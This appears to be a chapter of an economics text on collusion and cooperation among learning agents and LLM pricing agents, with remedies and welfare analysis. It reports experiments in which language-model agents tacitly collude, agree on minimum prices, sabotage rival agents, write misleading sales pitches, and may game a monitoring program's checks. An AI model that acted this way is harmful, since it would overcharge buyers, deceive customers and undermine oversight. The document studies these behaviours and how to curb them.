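Suppose the two sellers from the running example meet in every round. Each makes its cartel share of 22.5 units until one of them makes more, and after that both make 30 for good. A loyal seller earns 1012.5 a round. A cheat earns about 1139 once and 900 in every later round. If a dollar next round is worth δ dollars now, cheating doesn't pay when

δ ≥ (1139 − 1012.5) / (1139 − 900) ≈ 0.53.

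*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar condition for sellers that set prices, and shows that a less ambitious target requires less patience. If the two sellers aim only to keep total output at 54, a δ of 0.22 is enough. Sellers need more patience when they have poor information. If each seller notices only half of the other's breaches, the full cartel needs a δ of about 0.69.

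In 2020, the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello found that simple learning agents can arrive at such a strategy by trial and error. Their market had two sellers of similar products that cost 1 to make. The Nash price was about 1.47 and the cartel price about 1.92. Each agent used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. After every round, the agent updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

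new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The number α sets how fast the agent learns. The agent usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often as time passes. The last term in the formula makes punishment possible. If a price cut leads the rival to charge little too, the best estimate in that situation is low, which lowers the estimate for the cut.

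Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, describe how the agents in that study answered a price cut with cuts of their own, then slowly raised their prices again. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran Q-learning agents in the same market and found that they captured 86% of the extra profit available to a cartel (a profit-gain index of 0.86). When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut by 1.3 times as much in the next round, and the first agent lost money overall. A rival maximizing only its current profit would have matched less than half of the cut.

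### High prices without threats

Agents can also charge high prices because they have never discovered that a lower price would earn them more. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work showing that agents that explore too little can end up with high prices even if they remember too little to punish a rival. They also cite a related result about identical agents. If two copies of a program always try the same price at the same time, neither sees what happens when it undercuts the other.

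If the two sellers always make the same amount x, each earns x × (90 − 2x), which is highest when x is 22.5. Both agents would therefore learn that 22.5, the cartel output, is best. Neither would learn that it could earn 1139 by making 33.75 while the other makes 22.5, because whenever one tries 33.75, so does the other, and both earn about 759.

Many economists regard such cases as failures to optimise rather than collusion. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices can stay high even when both sellers do reasonably well for themselves and neither makes threats. In their model, seller 1 uses a no-regret agent, and seller 2 then chooses a pricing plan suited to the market this agent creates.

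For example, suppose a buyer will pay up to $1, neither seller has costs, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. Seller 2 charges 50 cents half the time and $1 the other half, whatever seller 1 does. If seller 1 charges 49 cents, it always makes the sale and earns 49 cents. If it charges 99 cents, it makes the sale half the time and earns 49.5 cents on average. A no-regret agent therefore learns to charge 99 cents. The buyer pays 74.5 cents on average, although competition could have pushed the price close to zero. Seller 2 earns 25 cents a round and could earn about 37 cents by spreading its prices more carefully.

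Seller 2 can't be threatening anyone, because its prices don't depend on what seller 1 does. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that something similar happens with any no-regret agent, as long as seller 2 does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. Their proofs guarantee only that prices stay above a small fraction of the monopoly price, but in their numerical results the fraction is about 74%.

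The result depends on two conditions. First, the sellers must not both use common no-regret methods such as multiplicative weights. If they do, prices in the simplest version of the model fall to the competitive level. Second, the sellers must compete on price. In the running example, where they choose quantities, seller 2's best fixed plan against a no-regret agent is to make 45 units. Seller 1 then learns to make 22.5, and the price falls from 40 to 32.5, so buyers gain.

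### Sellers run by language models

Q-learning agents may need millions of rounds of practice, which would be impractical for a real shop. Language models can set prices without this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested them in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, using the market of Calvano and colleagues. Two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. They could not message each other, but they saw past prices and kept notes for themselves.

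*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) summarises experiments that compared two sets of instructions, both of which told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One warned against actions that undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Prices settled above the Nash level with both, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level. When the researchers rewound some markets and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, the agent charged more.

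Garra repeated the main experiment with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. With the first set of instructions, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second set, the average price was below the Nash price. The tendency to collude therefore depends on both the model and the wording of the instructions.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with more sellers. The company gave between three and eight agents the same wholesale price and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the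 penny on a public listings board.

The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under perfect competition, so it matters how far the matched price was above cost. Anthropic links the problem to the similarity of its agents, which tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Real sellers may buy their agents from different companies, which could make coordination harder.

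Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers and four models, using the cheapest version each company offered. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, without communication. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds. The last column scales buyers' gain from 0 at the monopoly price to 1 at the Nash price.

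| Agents in the market | Profit-gain index | Average price | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

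Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50, both far above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped falling, so markets where Gemini faced Claude or DeepSeek tended to settle high. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices settled at 3.00, which drove away so many buyers that each seller earned less than half its Nash profit. The market with one agent of each kind came close to the Nash price. Only this last effect remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures, and only on one of two tests, so the other differences from mixing may be due to chance.

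The agents that led prices up did not gain the most. When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek agents 1.79. This small difference gave DeepSeek agents a profit-gain index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini agents. When the models competed in pairs, DeepSeek agents earned more than Claude agents, Claude agents more than Gemini agents, and all three more than GPT agents. A law against leading prices up would therefore often punish a seller that had gained less than its rivals.

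The agents rarely seemed to punish undercutting. When a rival undercut them after the first 30 rounds, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. Prices stayed high mainly because these agents had stopped adjusting them.

### How fragile the high prices are

Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion between language models often weakens once the sellers differ, as real sellers do. They used two agents in the market of Calvano and colleagues and varied one thing at a time. In one test, they told a patient agent to value future profit and an impatient one to maximise only the current round's profit. In another, one agent could see its rival's past prices and the other could not. The table shows how far the average price exceeded the Nash price.

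| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, same data | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one impatient | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, unequal data | +7% | +42% |
| Both impatient | about 0% | −29% |

Prices fell in every case, as the theory predicts. But the stronger model, GPT-5-mini, kept far more of its markup than DeepSeek-R1 when the sellers differed. Its prices were still more than a third above the Nash level and higher than those of two matched DeepSeek agents. GPT-5-mini had only five runs per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they don't suggest that differences between sellers will protect buyers from more capable agents.

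Other differences had mixed effects. A language model facing a Q-learning agent never settled on a stable price, and prices stayed between 2% and 8% above the Nash level. Pairing a large DeepSeek model with a smaller one barely changed the final price, though the agents took more than twice as long to reach it.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers grows, with prices 36% above the Nash level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. These figures understate the markups because they all use the Nash price for two sellers, 1.47, as the baseline, and the Nash price falls as sellers enter. For four sellers it is 1.33, as in Lee's experiment, so the observed price of 1.63 was about 23% above it. For five it is about 1.31, so the observed price of 1.51 was about 15% above it. Adding sellers beyond three lowered prices, but not to the competitive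 level.

Tran and Yu raise a different doubt. They use the usual economic definition, under which high prices are collusive only if a seller that cheats can expect punishment. To test for this, they copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compare how its rival behaves in the copy and the original.

In one experiment, a small language model trained against a rival that always copied its last price learned to keep its price high. When two copies of it competed, both charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit, but neither reacted to a 10% price cut by the other, so undercutting would have been profitable. A second model, trained against a rival that often undercut it, learned to match the rival's cuts. Two copies of this model charged the same high price and earned almost the same profit as the first pair, so prices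 and profits alone would not have revealed the difference between them. But the second pair matched a 10% cut in full, which made the cut unprofitable. This happened in four of nine training runs.

Tran and Yu tested nine pricing agents that they had neither trained nor told to punish. Only GPT-5.2 punished, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars but never started one. Tran and Yu also found that an agent told to care only about the current round produced the same statistical pattern that Fish and colleagues had read as a sign of punishment. This weakens the case that fear of retaliation explains the high prices in the GPT-4 experiment, although replacing the agents' notes did change what they charged.

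While a high price lasts, it makes no difference to buyers whether anyone enforces it. Keppo and colleagues use this point to defend measuring prices rather than motives. Enforcement matters more for predicting whether the price will last, since a single agent that learns to undercut could bring down a price that nobody enforces.

### A market without collusion

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, report a market in which self-interested agents did not collude. The agents were market makers, traders that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. Two agents with different training quoted different prices and competed for trades. Wang and colleagues suggest that collusion didn't arise because a random outside process set the asset's underlying price, so the agents couldn't manipulate it.

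This explanation is incomplete because the agents still chose the spread, which is what their customers pay. The set-up also made collusion unlikely, because the agents could not see one another's quotes and no two market makers learned at the same time. The first trained alone, and each of the others then trained against its fixed policy.

When two copies of the same self-interested agent met, they quoted almost the same prices in 47% of rounds. Their average spread was 4.24, compared with 4.19 when one copy traded alone, and together they earned about as much as the single agent had. A second seller therefore brought customers no benefit, which is less reassuring than the paper's conclusion. The copies had never trained together, so they had not learned to collude, but they didn't compete on price either.

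Customers did best when Wang and colleagues trained one agent only to reduce its rival's profit. When this agent faced the self-interested agent, the average spread fell to 3.65. In the two-seller formula, a negative concern weight similarly raises output and lowers prices.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, partly because sellers don't publish their algorithms. In the best-known study, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu looked at German petrol stations. According to Lee, their main finding was that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

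This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations track costs or predict demand, because a single adopter should have gained too. Tacit collusion fits the pattern better, but the pattern doesn't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts, failed to explore or stopped undercutting each other.

But collusion may not always need two similar programs. Lee also cites Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. A fast seller can respond to any price cut before a slower seller gains much from it, so the slower seller has less reason to cut.

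### What reduces collusion

Telling agents not to collude is the easiest remedy, but its effects vary. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two patient GPT-5-mini agents went from pricing 57% above the Nash price to 29% below it, barely above cost, when instructed to avoid collusion. Few sellers would willingly give an instruction that lowered their prices that much, and Keppo and colleagues note that a regulator might not be able to check whether sellers had given it.

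Garra compared a warning with two stronger measures, using the instructions that had led to higher prices. The table shows the average price on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Measure | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| Extra seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 |

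Under expected damages, a regulator subtracts a penalty from each seller's profit in every round. The penalty is the seller's accumulated overcharging multiplied by the chance of detection, which rises with the market price. The agents did not know the formula and saw only that high prices had become less profitable. The extra seller charged random prices centred on the old Nash price of 1.47. Its entry lowers the Nash price to about 1.38, and the agents charged less than that.

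Garra ran each version only seven times, so the ranking is tentative. Expected damages also require the regulator to estimate the Nash and monopoly prices. Adding the extra seller requires no such estimate, but someone has to supply its goods and bear any losses.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested public rules with automatic penalties. Pairs of language models, acting as firms, chose how much to make of two products. Without rules, the firms often divided the market, each concentrating on one product. The researchers then introduced a governance graph, a published set of rules that lists each firm's possible standings and what moves it between them. A firm could go from active to warned, fined and suspended, and could return to good standing if its behaviour improved. A program monitored output and applied the rules.

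The researchers scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) in 90 runs for each set of rules.

| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban in the instructions | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and the average score for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents was higher with the ban than without it. The governance graph lowered the average score for all six model pairings, including pairs from different companies.

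Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that collusion stops being profitable once the chance of a penalty multiplied by its cost equals or exceeds the extra profit from colluding. In the two-seller market, each seller gains an extra 112.5 a round by colluding. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, or about 354 for a cartel member, which would deter a seller whose chance of being fined was at least 32% in each round. In practice, the threat alone was rarely enough, and the program issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

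The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers scored collusion with the same two measures the program monitored, concentration and specialisation. Firms could have learned to pass the program's checks without treating buyers better. Average profits fell by 16%, but that figure includes the fines. Some specialisation may also have been efficient, since each firm could make one product more cheaply than the other. Penalties changed the agents' behaviour far more than words did, but a direct measure of buyers' gains would better show whether the change was worthwhile.

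Regulators could also inspect how the agents learn. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues discuss proposals to require low swap regret, meaning that an agent could not have earned much more by replacing one of its prices with another whenever it charged the first. If both sellers meet this standard, prices become competitive. But if only one does, prices can stay high, so a regulator would have to check every seller. In the earlier example with 50-cent and $1 prices, seller 1 would pass but seller 2 would fail, because it would have earned more by charging 98 cents every time against a rival charging 99 cents.

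### Why the profit-gain index can't identify harm

All of these remedies assume that restraint among sellers is harmful, but this isn't always so. When each unit did 36 worth of damage to people downstream, the best concern weight for the two polluting sellers was 1/3. Each seller then earns 972, so the profit-gain index is

(972 − 900) / (1012.5 − 900) = 0.64.

A regulator who saw only this number might open an investigation. The index would be the same if the same output caused no pollution, or if two boats cut their fishing from 60 hours to 54. The table shows how the move from 60 to 54 affects total surplus in each case.

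| Setting | Profit-gain index | Change in total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, no pollution | 0.64 | −198 |
| Two sellers, damage of 36 per unit | 0.64 | +18 |
| Two boats | 0.64 | +144 |

The index has the same value in all three cases because it uses only the agents' profits, which are identical. To distinguish the cases, an investigator needs to know what buyers lose and how much harm others avoid.

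A low index doesn't prove that buyers are safe, either. Lee's four GPT agents charged so much that buyers were worse off than under a cartel, yet their index was −0.15, which looks like fierce competition. The index was low because the sellers lost many sales by charging so much.

The index also depends on what leads the sellers to restrict output. The tax of 9 described earlier brings output to 54 and the price to 46, as does a concern weight of 1/3. But the tax also lowers the Nash profit to 729 each, which is what the sellers then earn, so the index is 0 under the tax and 0.64 under the concern weight, even though buyers pay the same price.

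Testing for punishment, as Tran and Yu do, doesn't solve this problem. The test would flag two self-interested polluters who held output at 54 units by threatening to make 30 each if either cheated. It would clear two agents with a concern weight of 1/3, who would make the same 54 units without threats, even though buyers, sellers and the people downstream would fare the same in both cases.

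## Whether a balance lasts under competitive pressure

Total surplus in the polluting sellers' market is highest when both agents have a concern weight of 1/3, but each principal chooses its own agent and can replace it. Suppose seller 1's principal switches to a selfish agent, which makes 33.75 units instead of 27. Seller 2's agent still gives some weight to seller 1's profit, so it cuts its output to 22.5. The table shows what the sellers earn.

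| | Seller 2's agent has w = 1/3 | Seller 2's agent has w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1's agent has w = 1/3 | 972 each | Seller 1: 759, seller 2: 1139 |
| Seller 1's agent has w = 0 | Seller 1: 1139, seller 2: 759 | 900 each |

Each principal earns more with a selfish agent, whatever the other does, but if both switch to selfish agents, each loses 72. Choosing an agent's motives is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, like the boat owners' choice of whether to share their profits.

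Society loses little at this stage, because total surplus falls only from 1458 to 1440. The greater risk is that the principals will go beyond self-interest.

### Aggressive agents as a commitment

A principal can sometimes earn more with an agent that doesn't simply maximize profit. Suppose seller 1's principal chooses an agent with w = −1, which maximizes its own profit minus its rival's. That agent's best response, (90 − (1 + w)x₂)/2, is 45 units whatever seller 2 produces. A selfish rival's best response is 22.5 units. Seller 1 earns 1012.5, as much as a cartel member, and seller 2 earns about 506.

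Economists call this strategic delegation. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who choose how to pay their managers. They found that when firms compete on quantity, owners pay managers more for extra production than it adds to profit. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, likewise found that such pay moves the market towards perfect competition.

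The tactic backfires when both principals use it. Two agents with w = −1 produce 90 units in total and earn nothing. If the principals can choose any weight, the only equilibrium in which both choose the same weight has w = −1/3. Total output is then 67.5 units, and each seller earns about 759 instead of 900.

Companies already give people incentives of this kind. *Organizational design* (2010) notes that pay schemes often compare a firm with its competitors or reward market share.

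An aggressive agent benefits its owner only if the rival responds by producing less. A learning rival can learn to do this without seeing the agent's reward function, because it can find out by trial and error that producing less is its best reply. Fershtman and Judd found that owners distort incentives less when they are uncertain about costs.

The pressure reverses when firms set prices for similar but not identical products. A firm usually cuts its output when a rival produces more, but raises its price when a rival does. Fershtman and Judd found that owners who compete on price encourage their managers to compete less aggressively, and Sklivas found that this moves the market closer to collusion. Principals may therefore give their pricing agents some concern for rivals out of self-interest. Such a balance could last, but buyers would pay higher prices.

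### Copying the most profitable seller

Principals may not work out the best reply at all. They may just copy whichever rival earns the most. Because both sellers receive the same price, the difference between their profits is

(x₁ − x₂) × (90 − Q).

As long as the price is above cost, the seller that produces more earns more. Suppose both sellers produce 30 units and seller 1 tries 33. Its profit falls from 900 to 891, but seller 2's falls to 810, so 33 looks like the better choice. Once seller 2 copies it, both earn 792. This can repeat until their combined output reaches 90, where the price only covers the cost. If one seller then produces x units instead of 45, its profit minus its rival's is −(x − 45)², so no change can put it ahead.

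The economist Mark Schaffer described this effect in the late 1980s. In 1997 Fernando Vega-Redondo proved that identical firms that copy the most profitable output, and occasionally experiment, produce at the competitive level almost all the time in the long run.

Agents that learn only from their own profits don't have this problem. Seller 1's agent would go back to 30 after its profit dropped from 900 to 891. The problem comes from comparing agents with one another, for example when a principal replaces any agent that earns less than its rival.

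The table shows how the outcome changes as both agents become more aggressive.

| Concern weight | Total output | Each seller earns | Total surplus without pollution | Total surplus with damage of 36 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 54 | 972 | 3402 | 1458 |
| 0 | 60 | 900 | 3600 | 1440 |
| −1/3 | 67.5 | 759 | 3797 | 1367 |
| −1 | 90 | 0 | 4050 | 810 |

In the clean market, aggression helps buyers more than it hurts sellers, so there is no reason to protect the balance. In the polluting market, it cuts total surplus by almost half. The two boats, which have the same payoffs as the sellers, would fish 90 hours and earn nothing, and there are no buyers to gain from their loss.

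### Overuse and deception in experiments

Anthropic saw an extreme case of overuse when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate and flooded the system with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled, so the size of the loss is unclear. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that this would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

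In another Anthropic experiment, agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity, as it does the collusion among its sellers. If this is right, a market of near-identical agents could lose its balance all at once, without one principal first gaining an advantage that others copy.

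Some conflicts stop escalating, though. Anthropic also told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents began sabotaging each other. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Rival sellers might find a truce harder to reach because their interests conflict, whereas these agents had only received contradictory orders.

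Agents can also compete by misleading customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. A model wrote two pitches for each product, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning pitches. The other also taught it to predict the customers' comments. A separate model checked the pitches for claims that misrepresented the product. For example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

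| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different rows of the table, the first and second. The 14.0% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

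The link between sales and deception is weak. Misrepresentation rose most in Qwen, which sold barely more than before. El and Zou also had no comparison group trained towards a different goal, so the change may come from further training in general. Still, misleading pitches became more common in all four cases. The sales gain also carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. Competing through false claims does not benefit buyers the way competing to produce more does.

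### Does selection favor aggression?

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when more successful strategies spread. They had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with the earlier example's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Twelve players then each played all the others. After every tournament, a copy of one player replaced another chosen at random, and players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude.

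ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies lowered their own scores, but lowered their opponents' scores more. With the standard prompt, they averaged 2.09 a round against cooperative strategies, which averaged 1.55. Two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3.00 each. A principal who compared only the two opponents' scores would copy the aggressive strategy. But in the larger group, cooperative and neutral players made up for their losses by playing one another.

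When each attitude started with four players, aggression took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. But cooperative players need enough partners. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive and cooperative strategies both averaged about 1.94, and aggression took over in 66% of runs, about what chance would give. Aggressive strategies usually took over more often when one action in ten was flipped at random. Willis and colleagues think this is because players couldn't tell an accident from an attack.

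*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. With an equal starting mix, cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutrality narrowly led in the other two. With an aggressive majority at the start and random errors, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs.

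Better-written strategies can weaken the advantage of cooperation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticized and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones' earnings rose from 61% to 91% of what the cooperative ones earned. Aggressive strategies then took over in 59% of runs, up from 12%, when they started in the majority and there were no errors.

Cooperation did worse in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* simulates 512 users who each choose a model and tell it to act selfishly or collectively. Users tend to copy others whose agents earn more. The table shows the population's final state, with welfare scaled from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

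| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a collective loss | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, which then earn enough for others to copy them, but this almost never happens in a group of 64. The agents also see only how many others cooperated, so they can't single out a defector. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, which would slow the decline in a real market.

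### Repeated play and reputation

The threat of future losses can keep principals from switching to selfish agents. Suppose each principal keeps an agent with w = 1/3 until the other is caught using a selfish one, after which both use selfish agents permanently. A principal who switches earns 1139 for one round and 900 in every later round, while one who stays earns 972 every round. Staying is the better choice if a dollar next round is worth at least 70 cents now.

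Selfish agents that threaten to retaliate can maintain the same output more easily. As calculated earlier, they need to value a dollar in the next round at only 22 cents. An agent with some concern for its rival cuts its output when the rival is selfish, which increases the reward for switching to selfishness.

Tewolde and colleagues, whose experiments with selfish language models came up earlier, compared several ways to sustain cooperation. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the payoffs after a simulation in which higher-earning models became more common.

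| Arrangement | What it needs | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | The same partners and no known final round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | Records of how each partner behaved | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation with longer records | Records of the partners' own partners too | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | A trusted third party with a published plan | 0.70 | 1.00 |
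| Contract | Enforceable payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection favored cooperation under all three arrangements where the researchers could test it, even though the models had instructions to maximize only their own points. This suggests that good rules support cooperation more reliably than kind motives do. However, Tewolde and colleagues note that everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under each arrangement, so cooperation isn't guaranteed.

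Surprisingly, the models cooperated less when they had more information about their partners' past behavior. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In theory, longer records should help because agents can use them to tell whether a partner defected out of greed or to punish someone else. Reputation may require agents that are better at judging records, as well as records that are accurate.

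### Binding commitments

As with the boat owners' profit sharing, an agreement that takes effect only if both principals sign removes the temptation to switch. But someone must check which agent each principal uses, because a principal could sign and then secretly retrain its agent. The agreement also has to cover any replacement agent.

A newcomer can leave the original sellers worse off with their agreement than without it. Suppose a selfish third seller enters while the first two remain bound to give each other's profit a weight of 1/3. The first two earn about 496 each and the newcomer earns 661. Without the agreement, each of the three would earn about 506. A lasting agreement therefore has to include newcomers or keep them out, and keeping them out can harm buyers.

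### Learning rules that punish withdrawal

Principals could instead build the punishment into how their agents learn. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of learning algorithm as a game between principals. They look for a pair of algorithms that maximizes an agreed measure of welfare and gives neither principal anything to gain by switching to another algorithm.

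Their agents work in blocks of time. During a normal block, each agent learns and follows the policy that is best for both. If the other agent departs from this plan, the agent punishes it in the next block by learning and following a policy that keeps the other's payoff low. The agent then returns to cooperation, so one breach doesn't end cooperation for good.

Clifton and Riché proved that this works for two agents if the principals agree on the measure of welfare, each agent can check whether the other is following the cooperative algorithm, and punishment leaves an agent worse off than cooperation would. The proof also assumes that early actions have no permanent effect on the environment, which they call unrealistic. For example, a fishery that boats can empty for good doesn't meet this condition.

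In one set of experiments, agents couldn't inspect each other's algorithms, so they used a statistical test to judge whether the other's actions looked cooperative. Two such agents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game where each player should leave the other's coins alone. When one of these agents faced an ordinary selfish learner in the coin game, it punished the learner but earned very little itself. The agents also needed careful tuning, because otherwise one could mistake a different but equally good route to a coin for a breach of cooperation.

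Punishment would be expensive in the two-seller market too. To leave its rival with no possible profit, a seller would have to make 90 units and earn nothing itself. A principal might be tempted to turn the punishment off after a breach, and if the other principal expected this, the threat would no longer work.

### Rewards, penalties and taxes

An outside institution can take over enforcement. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, Ogbo, Song and Han (2025) modelled pairs of firms choosing between a more profitable technology and a less profitable one. If both choose the same technology, each gets only a fraction α of its benefit, so a lower α means fiercer competition. Firms can promise to choose different technologies and to have the firm that gets the more profitable one compensate the other. The institution has a limited budget for rewarding firms that keep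 this promise or penalizing those that break it. Firms tend to copy more successful ones.

Firms coordinated more when competition was fierce. Both technologies cost 1, and the weaker one brings a benefit of 2. In one version of the model, the stronger one brings 3. If a rival has already chosen the stronger technology, a firm earns 3α − 1 by choosing it too, or 1 by choosing the weaker one, where a lower α means fiercer competition. When α is below 2/3, the firm does better with the weaker technology, even without a promise. Fierce competition therefore supports the agreement in this model, whereas each of the two sellers gains by breaking their agreement.

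Ogbo and colleagues' results are mixed on whether rewards work better than penalties, although the researchers conclude that rewards do, especially under fierce competition and when firms are quick to copy success. In the version above, rewards led by up to 31 percentage points in some settings, and penalties led by up to 11 in others. When the stronger technology brought 6, penalties usually did slightly better across the budgets tested. The model measures how often firms coordinate, not whether buyers or society benefit.

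In the two-seller market, penalties would be cheaper than rewards. A principal gains at most about 167 a round by switching from w = 1/3 to a selfish agent, so a penalty of 168 would deter it, and nobody would pay if both complied. A reward of 168 to each principal would work equally well, but the institution would have to pay 336 every round to protect a gain in total surplus of only 18. If administration used up more than about 5% of that money, the loss would exceed the gain. Under either scheme, the institution would have to verify the agents' motives.

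A pollution tax avoids this problem because it works even when agents are selfish, but the right rate can change as they grow more aggressive. If imitation has already pushed the market to the competitive level, the earlier tax of 9 leaves output at 81 and total surplus at about 1094, well below the maximum of 1458.
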